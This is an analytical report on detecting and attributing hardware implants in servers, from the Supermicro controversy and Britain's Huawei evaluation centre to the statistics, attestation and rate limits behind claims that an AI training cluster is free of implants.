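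The technical details of the tampered typewriters in Moscow stayed secret for a long time. An earlier edition of *Learning from the Enemy* carries Top Secret markings, and the NSA published its history 28 years after the discovery. That makes the lack of a public circuit diagram or X-ray from 2015 less surprising, but only if the government held all the evidence. It held the evidence in Moscow because it owned the typewriters and could ship them home, whereas the servers in Bloomberg's story belonged to the companies.

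Some discoveries of tampered hardware probably stay secret. The 2009 intelligence estimate that The Intercept obtained attributed part of its uncertainty to the "unwillingness of victims and investigating agencies to report incidents". GUNMAN makes it believable that the government could hold a few altered boards and keep the details classified. It gives little support to the idea that an operation involving almost 30 companies could go more than ten years without a specimen becoming public.

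### Evidence of who did it

Examining a board can show what an implant does and sometimes roughly when someone installed it, but rarely who ordered the work. Anyone can buy common chips or copy another group's code and soldering. Tampering during shipping makes the culprit even harder to identify, because many people handle a parcel on its way to the buyer.

The bugs in the typewriters offered more clues than most implants would. Their circuits were too advanced for an amateur, and their signals went to a listening post near the embassy, in a city where the Soviet authorities controlled almost everything. Even so, Maneki writes only that Soviet intelligence "most likely" installed the bugs while customs officials had the machines. The FBI tried to use inventory records to trace each typewriter's arrival, location and user, but failed because the State Department destroyed such records every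 two years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three countries could have built an implant, and that investigators start with probabilities of 60% for country A, 30% for B and 10% for C. If each would have built the same part, examining it leaves those figures unchanged. Investigators then find that a company linked to A ordered the parts. Suppose they had a 40% chance of finding such a record if A was responsible, and a 2% chance if B or C was responsible and had framed A:

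```
A   0.60 x 0.40  =  0.240     96.8%
B   0.30 x 0.02  =  0.006      2.4%
C   0.10 x 0.02  =  0.002      0.8%
```

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the order, and the order's value as evidence depends on the 2% figure. If an intelligence service often lays false trails, that figure would be higher and the conclusion weaker.

Purchase records can also lead to a front company and no further. The pagers carried Gold Apollo's name, but its chairman told reporters that BAC had made them and that they contained a chip his company did not use, according to Michigan Public (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that a German broadcaster found little more at BAC's Budapest address than a sheet of paper with the company's name on it. BAC's chief executive denied direct involvement. Investigators needed other evidence to connect the front company to its owner. A US official told the American broadcaster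 NPR that Israel had told Washington it was responsible, and in November 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

Factory records, such as a change order, a delivery record for unexplained parts or a list of who worked on a production run, can show where someone altered a board and which manager allowed it. They won't necessarily show who paid him. An intercepted message can show that, but agencies seldom publish one because doing so tells the target how they obtained it.

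An admission is usually the best evidence, though a government may take credit for someone else's success or exaggerate its part in one. Netanyahu's statement is credible because it agreed with the company records and earlier statements by officials. The author of the NSA's 2010 article did not expect the public to read it, which makes it credible too.

The intercepts and phone tracking that Bloomberg's sources described would be the right sort of evidence against China's army, but none of it is public. Even if the FBI released an altered board, the allegation against the army would still depend on what two unnamed people heard in briefings.

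## Who could settle a disputed claim

Whoever settles a dispute over implants needs access to the suspect boards and design files, the skill to examine them, independence from both sides and the freedom to publish. Even a flawless laboratory examination can fail to persuade anyone if one side chose the laboratory, paid it and decided what to publish. The table scores nine candidates on these four requirements, from 0 (none) to 3 (full). The scores are rough judgments, and some could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

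| Possible judge | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish | In the Supermicro case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused vendor | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Denied knowledge and hired an outside firm |
| Customer said to be a victim | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Apple and Amazon denied finding chips, but published no examination of a board |
| Auditor paid by either | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Found nothing, and its client announced the result |
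| Intelligence agency | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Officials said they had no evidence or declined to comment |
| National laboratory | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None has announced an examination |
| University laboratory | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Nobody supplied a suspect board |
| Court | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | None appears to have ruled on the chips |
| Legislature | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Senators asked questions and received letters |
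| News organisation holding a board | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bloomberg produced no board |

A judge needs all four qualities, so adding up each row would be misleading. An intelligence agency that has a tampered board could know the truth without settling the dispute in public. A university could publish its findings, but only if someone gave it a board to examine.

Apple and Amazon were the closest to being able to settle Bloomberg's 2018 claim about implants in Supermicro servers. They owned the servers and had the money to hire outside laboratories. But both had denied the story the day it appeared, so finding a chip later would have embarrassed them. National laboratories have the skill, but they answer to a government that may prefer to share the results privately. The US Department of Energy, for example, gave its laboratories' analysis of Chinese inverters to energy companies.

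A vendor can't clear itself, even if it is honest. In October 2018 Supermicro asked its customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen". A vendor may also not know what its own people are doing. After prosecutors brought the export charges in March 2026, Liang (2026) wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the alleged schemes had deceived the company's internal compliance team. The case is unrelated to implants, but it shows that a sincere assurance from headquarters guarantees little.

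### The Nardello audit

Supermicro commissioned an outside review in October 2018. On 11 December, its chief executive, Charles Liang, and two other executives told customers in a letter that the investigators had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Supermicro, 2018). The investigators had tested a "representative sample" that included the type of board in Bloomberg's illustration, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards.

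The letter didn't name the investigators, but a person familiar with the work told Reuters they were Nardello & Co, an international investigations firm (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). The same person said that Nardello had also examined software and design files, and had found no unauthorised parts and no signals being sent out.

Supermicro attached no report to the letter and does not appear to have published one since, though Menn's source said customers could ask for more detail. The letter doesn't give the number of boards, their batches or the laboratory methods. It also leaves unclear whether Nardello tested boards that Apple and Amazon had owned. Menn's source spoke of "versions" sold to the two companies, which suggests that the tested boards were the same models but came from somewhere else. Those boards could be clean even if Apple's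 were not, especially if the attackers had altered only certain customers' orders.

The check of the design files is also weaker than it sounds. If plant managers changed the designs, as Bloomberg reported, Supermicro's own files could still have been unaltered. Comparing those files with the factories' copies would have been a much better test, but neither the letter nor Menn mentions such a comparison.

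The size of the sample matters too. Suppose that one board in 200 carried an implant and Nardello tested 100 boards chosen at random (both numbers are invented). There would be a 61% chance that the sample contained no altered board. The audit is therefore some evidence against widespread tampering, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is without the report. Supermicro wrote that the announcement "should lay to rest" the accusations. Bloomberg reported the result in BloombergQuint's *Super Micro Says Third-Party Test Found No Malicious Hardware* but did not withdraw its story.

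### Lawsuits

In December 2018 Supermicro was still reviewing its legal options, according to Menn's source. No court appears to have ruled on whether the chips existed, and a lawsuit might not have produced such a ruling.

A defamation suit against Bloomberg could have produced evidence, because American courts can order both sides to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Supermicro could have asked what the reporters knew, and Bloomberg could have asked for test records, design files and customers' complaints. But laws in New York and California protect journalists who refuse to name confidential sources. If the court had treated Supermicro as a public figure, the company would also have had to prove that Bloomberg knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. Bloomberg could have won on that point even if no chip existed. Both states allow only one year to sue for defamation,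 so the deadline passed in October 2019 for the original report and in February 2022 for the second.

If nobody had told Supermicro about the chips, it could have won a shareholder suit without the court deciding whether they were real. US law normally delays the exchange of evidence in such cases until the judge has refused to dismiss the claim, and most cases that survive end in settlement. The state secrets privilege could also have kept the FBI's evidence out of any of these suits.

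### What Congress obtained

Several senators asked questions within days of the 2018 report. Three Democrats called on the Trump administration to look into the report, according to *Cortez Masto, Markey, Brown Demand Answers from Administration* (2018), published by Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's office. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Apple, Amazon and Supermicro asking for answers and a briefing for his staff, The Hill reported in *Lawmakers press Super Micro for answers on hacking concerns*.

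Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal asked Supermicro to answer eight questions by 17 October. According to MacTrast, they acknowledged Apple's and Amazon's denials but thought the matter too important to take those denials at face value. Their questions included whether Supermicro had ever found tampered hardware and whether the Chinese government had ever requested its confidential security information.

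Perry Hayes, the president of Supermicro's Dutch company, replied on the due date. *Super Micro Tells Senators No Evidence of Chinese Hardware Hack* (Dennis, 2018) quotes him as writing that the company had seen no evidence of unauthorised parts, and that no agency or customer had reported any. Hayes denied knowing of such parts, and his reply added nothing to what Supermicro had already told the press.

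The public knows of two letters that Congress received, one of them from Apple. Amazon admits that the contractor's report on Elemental exists, and a committee could have subpoenaed it. The intelligence committees could also have questioned the FBI behind closed doors. If any committee did either, it has not said so publicly.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain tried a more permanent arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which had become a major supplier after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In 2010, Huawei agreed to open a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its products for security weaknesses. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre was part of Huawei and "fully funded by the company".

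The first duty of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level intelligence officers need, and the centre's managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) says that his successor was chosen by a panel that had a GCHQ official as chair and included a Huawei executive. Huawei then ratified the appointment.

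The Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mostly from government and the phone companies. Every year, the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports, but they did not assess the quality of the technical work.

In 2015 and 2016 the board advised the government that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance", and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explained why in unusual detail. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of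 Huawei's base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that by then dealt with Huawei, blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but they could not confirm that it was the code running in British networks. They would have had to build the same program from the source themselves, and Huawei's build process was too disorderly for that. By the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's standard, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Similarly, anyone who inspects circuit boards must show that they match the ones in the customer's racks, which Supermicro's letter about the Nardello audit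 did not do. The centre is otherwise a limited precedent for implants, because the technical findings in its 2019 report are about software.

Huawei's funding clearly didn't buy praise. The arrangement worked because the government chose which products the centre examined, outsiders checked its independence, and the board published embarrassing findings. Supermicro's audit had none of these safeguards, as far as is publicly known. Even with them, Huawei kept some influence over the centre's work. In its 2021 report, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products. Auditors also found that Huawei had been late with six of nine hardware deliveries, though the board thought this had done no harm.

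American sanctions on Huawei then disrupted the centre. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a new company that was not on the US sanctions list. The NCSC had already advised phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products, because the sanctions might prevent it from giving enough assurance about those products. The UK government later made it a legal requirement to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued*.

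The public reports also stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, and said the centre's work was continuing. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The public can therefore lose the means to judge an inspector's work even when the inspector keeps its access and skill.

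### A test that both sides could accept

No single judge scores well on everything, so the parties could divide the job among several. The procedure below assumes that someone has at least six suspect boards of one model.

1. Both sides sign a statement of the claim, such as "these boards carry a part, absent from the approved design, that changes the firmware reaching the BMC".
2. The vendor chooses one laboratory and the accuser chooses another. Those two laboratories choose a third.
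3. A custodian whom both sides trust seals the suspect boards and keeps the chain of custody.
4. An engineer who works for neither side fits harmless but working implants to nine more boards. Some replace resistors, some sit on empty pads and some are inside network sockets.
5. The custodian adds nine clean boards. The engineer removes and refits an ordinary part on some of them, so that fresh solder doesn't give away the tampered ones.
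6. The custodian covers the serial numbers, gives every board a code, and publishes a hash of the key so that nobody can change it later.
7. The laboratories publish their methods and agree on what counts as tampering before they receive any boards. Each verdict must be "tampered", "not tampered" or "cannot tell".
8. The custodian divides the 24 boards into three sets, each with two suspects, three tampered controls and three clean ones. Each laboratory examines one set, and then the sets rotate under new codes until all three laboratories have seen every board.
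9. The laboratories open suspect parts only after the last rotation, with observers from both sides.
10. The custodian publishes the key, the reports and the raw data on a date fixed at the start, whatever the result.

The controls show whether a laboratory can tell boards with implants from clean ones. Suppose its verdicts count only if it finds at least eight of the nine implants and wrongly flags no more than one clean board. A laboratory that tossed a coin for each board would pass about once in 2,600 tries. But the controls test only for the kinds of implant the engineer thought of, so he should include some that he expects the laboratories to miss.

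The clean boards must come from a source both sides trust, such as a batch made before the alleged operation began or a new batch built under supervision from archived design files.

Scientists ran a similar test on the Shroud of Turin in 1988. Laboratories in Arizona, Oxford and Zurich each dated a piece of the cloth along with control samples of known age, and the British Museum helped to supervise. All three dated the shroud to the Middle Ages. The containers carried only codes, but the laboratories could recognise the shroud by its distinctive weave. They could also recognise server boards from 2014 if the control boards were newer and cleaner. Critics still dispute the Turin result because all the pieces came from one corner of the cloth, which they argue was a later repair.

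### Two findings against one

Suppose that each laboratory detects 90% of implants and wrongly flags 5% of clean boards, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 40 that a particular suspect board carries an implant. The laboratories' verdicts on that board would have these effects:

| Laboratories that say "tampered" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an implant |
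|---|---|---|
| Three | 5,832 | 99.3% |
| Two | 34 | 46% |
| One | 1/5 | 0.5% |
| None | 1/857 | 0.003% |

A majority verdict would leave this reader close to undecided. Even the ratio of 34 is optimistic, because nine clean controls can't measure the false alarm rate precisely. A laboratory that wrongly flags 28% of clean boards would still judge all nine correctly about 5% of the time. The laboratories' errors also may not be independent, since three that rely on the same X-ray method could all misread the same odd inductor.

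It also matters which laboratory disagrees, because a finding that hurts the party who chose the laboratory deserves more weight. Suppose the vendor's laboratory detects 70% of implants with 1% false alarms, and the accuser's detects 95% with 15% false alarms. If the accuser's laboratory and the neutral one report an implant and the vendor's does not, the likelihood ratio is about 35. If the vendor's laboratory and the neutral one report an implant and the accuser's does not, the ratio is about 74.

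If two laboratories find something and a third does not, the parties should therefore settle the split with a repeat test rather than a majority vote. The two laboratories should give the third the exact position of the part and instructions for triggering its malicious behaviour, and the third should try to repeat the result in front of observers. If it succeeds, the disagreement is settled. If it shows that the part is an ordinary component with an ordinary function, the accusation fails for that board. Otherwise the parties should report the claim as "unresolved", and they should agree beforehand to use that word.

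This works only because all three laboratories examine the same boards. If each examined different boards, a two-to-one split might simply mean that the attackers had altered some boards and not others.

### Who would have to agree

| Party | What it would have to supply | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Layout files, parts lists and old boards | The files are trade secrets, and it regards its own audit as having closed the matter |
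| Apple and Amazon | Servers from 2014 and 2015, with purchase records | They have probably scrapped most of them, and a find would contradict their denials |
| Bloomberg | The model, batch or serial numbers, if it has them | The details might expose a source, and a clean result would hurt its reputation |
| US government | Any boards in its custody | They may be classified, and releasing them could reveal how it found them |
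| The laboratories | Their names and complete results | Either side might sue them or stop sending them work |

Supermicro's objection about trade secrets is the easiest to resolve. The laboratories could study the layout files under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the section of the layout around a suspect part. The government's refusal would hinder the investigation most. If the FBI holds the only altered boards, the laboratories would spend months examining clean ones.

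The parties would also have to pay in advance, so nobody could withhold the fees after a bad result. Thoroughly examining 24 boards in three laboratories would cost more than $7 million, even at the low end of FitzPatrick's six- or seven-figure estimate for a thorough examination. The actual cost would probably be lower, since the laboratories would learn a good deal from the first few boards.

A university could run a smaller version without anyone's consent by buying used Supermicro boards of the type shown in Bloomberg's illustration. It would have no layout files and no reason to think that any given board came from an altered batch, so finding nothing would prove little. But if it found a working implant, it could publish the evidence and let Supermicro, Apple and the FBI examine the same board.

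## Judging a claim that an AI cluster is clean

A few clean second-hand boards would prove little about Supermicro, and AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. They train and run their models on clusters of thousands of servers, mostly built by other companies. A clean claim is a public statement that such a cluster contains no implants, or that a search found none. The first version covers every part on every board, while the second depends on the search method.

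If a cluster without implants always passes the search, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is one minus the chance that the search would have found an implant if there were any. A search with a 95% chance of success gives a ratio of 0.05, which cuts odds of 1 to 40 that the cluster contains implants to 1 to 800. A search with a 3% chance of success gives a ratio of 0.97, which only cuts them to about 1 to 41. Anyone judging a claim that a cluster is clean therefore has to estimate how likely the search was to find an implant.

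### What companies tell the public

"We know of none", "we looked and found none" and "we have controls against it" can all sound like the same reassurance. The table sorts some public statements from server makers, chip designers and AI developers.

| Company and date | Statement | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, October 2018 | No knowledge of unauthorised parts | Knows of none | Anything that nobody reported to it |
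| Amazon and Apple, October 2018 | Never found malicious chips | Found none | Chips their staff missed, and every machine bought since |
| Supermicro, December 2018 | Outside investigators found no malicious hardware | Looked and found none | The number of boards, their batches and the methods |
| Apple, June 2024 | Images the parts of its own AI servers before sealing them | Controls | The results and the detection rate |
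| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard for its most capable model at the time | Controls | State programmes that specifically target the company |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommends security up to the fourth of RAND's five levels | Controls | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | Its chips contain no back doors | Denial of fact about its own designs | Parts that somebody else adds to a board |

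No company claims in these statements that an AI cluster is free of implants. The omission is not suspicious, because an honest security chief could hardly vouch for every soldered part in machines that someone else built.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed its 2025 standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The standard doesn't cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, and a factory implant of the kind Bloomberg described would come from such a programme. Even full compliance with the standard is therefore not evidence that no such implant exists.

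Apple's statement comes closest to describing an inspection. It concerns Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers Apple designed. Apple wrote that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server, activates a tamper switch and checks the machine again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It also designed the service so that an attacker who compromised one server could not direct a chosen person's requests to that server, evidently because it did not want to rely on its inspectors catching everything.

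Many AI developers rent their machines from cloud companies, so they may be unable to open them for inspection. A developer's assurance that a cluster is clean may then repeat the cloud provider's, which may repeat the server maker's. If all three companies rely on the same inspection, their combined assurances are no stronger evidence than that inspection. Similarly, the British and American agencies added little evidence in 2018 when they endorsed Apple's and Amazon's assessments.

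### What resisting the most capable states would take

The security levels Google DeepMind uses come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. For each of five levels, SL1 to SL5, the report describes the attackers that a system could probably resist and the measures it would need. Hardware becomes important from SL3 upwards.

| Level | Attackers it should resist | Hardware measures |
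|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reviewed suppliers; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Code audits and validation of hardware; hardware limits on output; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key components; rigorous routine inspections; hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; eight independent layers |

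For SL3, RAND recommends "avoiding companies with allegations of espionage or undermining security", so Bloomberg's story might count against Supermicro even if it was false. That may be sensible caution for a buyer, but a developer who meets SL3 by choosing reputable suppliers has not shown that the boards match their designs.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in mid-2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The report deals mainly with theft. RAND notes that some of its measures could help keep a system's behaviour correct, but that was not the report's purpose, so a developer's claim to meet SL4 does not specifically cover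 an implant that sabotages training.

A more recent draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), tries to turn SL5 into requirements. Written for a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force, it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for buyers to test a sample of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, before accepting a delivery. The tests check that a chip keeps its memory hidden from the host computer, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. Passing them shows that these security features work, but a chip with a hidden back door could also pass them all.

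The draft separately requires physical inspection by X-ray, material analysis and electrical testing, before first use and periodically afterwards. It sets no sample size or detection rate, so two companies could meet this requirement with very different chances of finding an implant. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. Their acknowledgements include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Rob Joyce, the NSA official who in 2018 asked for someone to hand him a board. The authors caution that being listed does not imply endorsement, and helping with a draft does not commit a company to meet it.

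In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on protecting research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list supply chain verification among the tasks that can take years. They advise developers who might need the highest levels of security to plan for it now, and say that such developers might need government help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would both have to trust, and concludes that it is unclear what would give them mutual confidence in its hardware. Even a well-funded developer today would therefore struggle to defend an unqualified claim that its cluster is free of implants from the kind of attackers Bloomberg described.

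### How many boards to inspect

Suppose that a cluster has 100,000 server boards, that an attacker has altered ten of them, and that inspectors examine 300 boards chosen at random with a test that never misses. Each altered board has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the inspectors will probably miss all ten:

```
N = boards in the cluster      100,000
k = altered boards                  10
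n = boards inspected               300

chance of finding at least one  =  1 - (1 - n/N)^k
                                =  1 - 0.997^10
                                =  3%
```

They would have to inspect about 25,900 boards, more than a quarter of the cluster, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered board. If the test detects only 90% of implants, they would have to inspect about 28,800. The next table shows how strongly the result depends on the number of altered boards, again assuming a perfect test.

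| Boards inspected | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered | 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 25,900 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If all 300 boards in a sample are clean, we can exclude a rate of altered boards above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have left the sample clean less than 5% of the time. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean items. In a cluster of 100,000 boards, the limit is about 1,000 altered boards. In a cluster of 1,000, it is about ten, or slightly fewer because the sample covers nearly a third of the cluster.

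A company could truthfully announce that it is "95% confident that at least 99% of our boards are clean" even if the cluster contained several hundred implants. The figure also doesn't mean that the cluster has a 95% chance of containing none. The clean sample would be 97% as likely with exactly ten altered boards as with none (a likelihood ratio of 0.97), so it lowers the odds of ten altered boards only from 1 to 40 to about 1 to 41.

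The figure of 28,800 assumes that the test has an independent 10% chance of missing each implant. In practice, misses would probably be correlated. If all ten implants are identical and look like ordinary resistors, inspectors could check every board in the cluster and find none of them. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kinds of implant used to measure it.

A weak test on every board can be better than an excellent test on a few. Suppose a quick X-ray catches only 30% of implants, but the operator X-rays all 100,000 boards. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten implants is 1 - 0.7^10, or 97%. If the misses are perfectly correlated, the chance is 30%, which is still ten times the chance from 300 perfect examinations. The drawback is that if the X-ray wrongly flags 1% of clean boards, engineers have about 1,000 boards to examine more closely,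 and they will be tempted to dismiss the last few hundred without examining them.

### Chosen targets and ruined boards

An attacker targeting a particular victim may need to alter very few boards. If the attacker alters one board instead of ten, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes an altered board falls from 3% to 0.3%. In all three proven cases of tampering described earlier, the attackers chose specific targets, so it is natural to assume that a foreign state singling out a cluster would alter only a few boards.

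Targeting also makes a badly chosen sample nearly worthless. Inspectors can check spare boards from a warehouse without stopping a training run, but an attacker who wants access to a model has little reason to alter spares. If the inspectors choose at random from the machines in use, the chance that a sample of a given size includes an altered machine depends on how many the attacker altered, not on which ones.

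The inspectors can improve their chances by sampling from the machines an attacker would most want to alter. Suppose that 2,000 of the boards belong to servers that store encryption keys or manage the other servers, and that all ten altered boards are among them. If the inspectors draw their sample of 300 from those 2,000, the chance of finding at least one altered board rises from 3% to about 80%. An attacker who learns of this plan can alter other machines instead, so part of the sample should still come from the whole cluster.

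Destructive tests create a different problem, because a board cut up to reveal its inner layers can't go back into service. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered boards this way, the operator would have to destroy over a quarter of the cluster. Even a smaller destructive sample is evidence only about the remaining boards, which nobody has tested. If the operator replaces 300 destroyed boards, the new ones are untested too.

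Cost rules out a thorough search long before that. FitzPatrick's low estimate for a complete examination is $100,000 per board. At that price, examining 25,900 boards would cost about $2.6 billion. The price would fall with practice, but an operator will almost certainly have to combine quick tests on many boards with slow ones on a few. A claim that a cluster is clean should say how many boards received each test. Otherwise a reader may think the laboratory opened the chips on 3,000 boards when it opened them on three.

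An inspection result also becomes outdated as technicians replace boards. At a hypothetical replacement rate of 5% a year, a cluster that passed a complete inspection in January would contain about 5,000 uninspected boards by December.

### What attestation covers

Developers and cloud companies often rely on attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware and software it has loaded, and a remote party can check that report. Attestation is attractive for large clusters because a computer can check 100,000 reports in the time a technician takes to remove one board.

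The process starts with a small piece of code that the manufacturer builds permanently into a chip. When the device powers on, this code hashes the next piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the piece after it, and so on. The checker sends the device a random number, and the device signs the number together with the hashes, using a secret key the manufacturer put in the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The checker then confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the hashes match approved versions.

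| Tampering | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware that the device hashes | Usually |
| A dummy machine without a genuine chip | Yes, because it has no key to sign with |
| Altered firmware on some other part of the board | Only if the device hashes that part's firmware too |
| An implant that changes the BMC's settings but not its code | Only if the hash includes the settings |
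| A device that copies data on its way to memory | No |
| A back door in the chip that signs the report | No |

Attestation is therefore much better at finding firmware implants than hardware implants. It would help detect the altered BIOS code that the Pentagon supposedly found in 2010, if the approved version was clean. Hudson's device, which altered only the BMC's settings, might pass. A device that substitutes other firmware after the check, as the tools from Wood's company do, might also pass. Flaws in the checking code, like those Binarly found, can also let altered firmware through.

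In 2025 academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on confidential computing, which uses encryption to hide a program and its data from the owner of the machine that runs them. In each attack, the researchers placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory, where it could observe or redirect the encrypted data. The Battering RAM device cost about $50 to make. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address the same way, so the researchers could learn from repeated patterns or replay old data. The WireTap and TEE.fail teams extracted secret keys that sign attestation reports, which let them forge reports from machines that no longer protected anything.

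These devices are hardware implants by the definition used in the Supermicro case, and they sit on a data path as Bloomberg's chip supposedly did. The researchers needed physical access to a server, which most hackers lack, but a corrupt technician or someone who intercepts a shipment would have it. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that they had never claimed to protect against such physical attacks.

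Commercial threat models for AI accelerators also leave out physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to keep their memory private and verify their code. An attacker who defeats that protection may therefore not need to tamper with the accelerator itself. Anyone who cites attestation to claim that a cluster is clean should say whether the checker assumed that nobody had physically tampered with the machine. If the checker assumed this, the attestation can't also be evidence for it.

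Better chips could reduce the problem, but buyers have trouble finding out how secure existing chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on interviews with hardware security experts, who said that chip companies rarely hire leading research laboratories to try to break their products. One expert said that whenever security researchers had obtained a hardware security module, a device built specifically to protect keys, they had broken its security guarantees.

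Seals on the machines may be quicker to add. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting accelerators in existing data centres with protection that would show whether anyone had opened them, and estimates that the project would take 2 to 10 person-years. The designers would have to allow for maintenance, since a technician who opens servers every day has a legitimate reason to break a seal. A seal also wouldn't reveal an implant that was already there when the seal was applied.

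### Limiting what an implant could do

A developer can make a useful promise to limit how fast data leaves the servers holding its model's weights, without claiming that its cluster is clean. RAND describes such a server that can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying one terabyte, the size of some large models in 2024, would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, and copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

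The limit works against any implant that has to use the connection, wherever the implant is on the board. An implant with its own radio could avoid the connection, which is one reason the SL5 draft also calls for shielded racks. The limit does little to protect an encryption key, which an implant could send out in less than a second, and it doesn't stop an implant from corrupting a training run. But an afternoon is enough for an outside engineer to test the claim that an implant would need at least 28 years to send out the model, and is not enough to test the claim that the cluster has no implants.

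### Are these the machines in use?

Even a perfect inspection can't establish that a cluster is clean if somebody shows the inspectors the wrong machines. In an export case they brought in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that this happened with Supermicro servers. The inspectors were checking whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia or had gone to China, where the US restricts sales of advanced AI chips.

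The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To fool the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. The press release includes photographs of replicas that the defendants allegedly staged for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025.

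Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Prosecutors say that before the inspectors came, two men used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment dates this to December 2025 and alleges that one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer.

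Sun, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged with him, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, remains a fugitive. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved.

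Tom's Hardware gave 2 November 2026 as the start date for Liaw's trial, but MLex's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* reports a delay until March 2027. Fortune (2026) also reports a postponement, after Liaw's lawyer argued that a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro could produce documents relevant to his defence.

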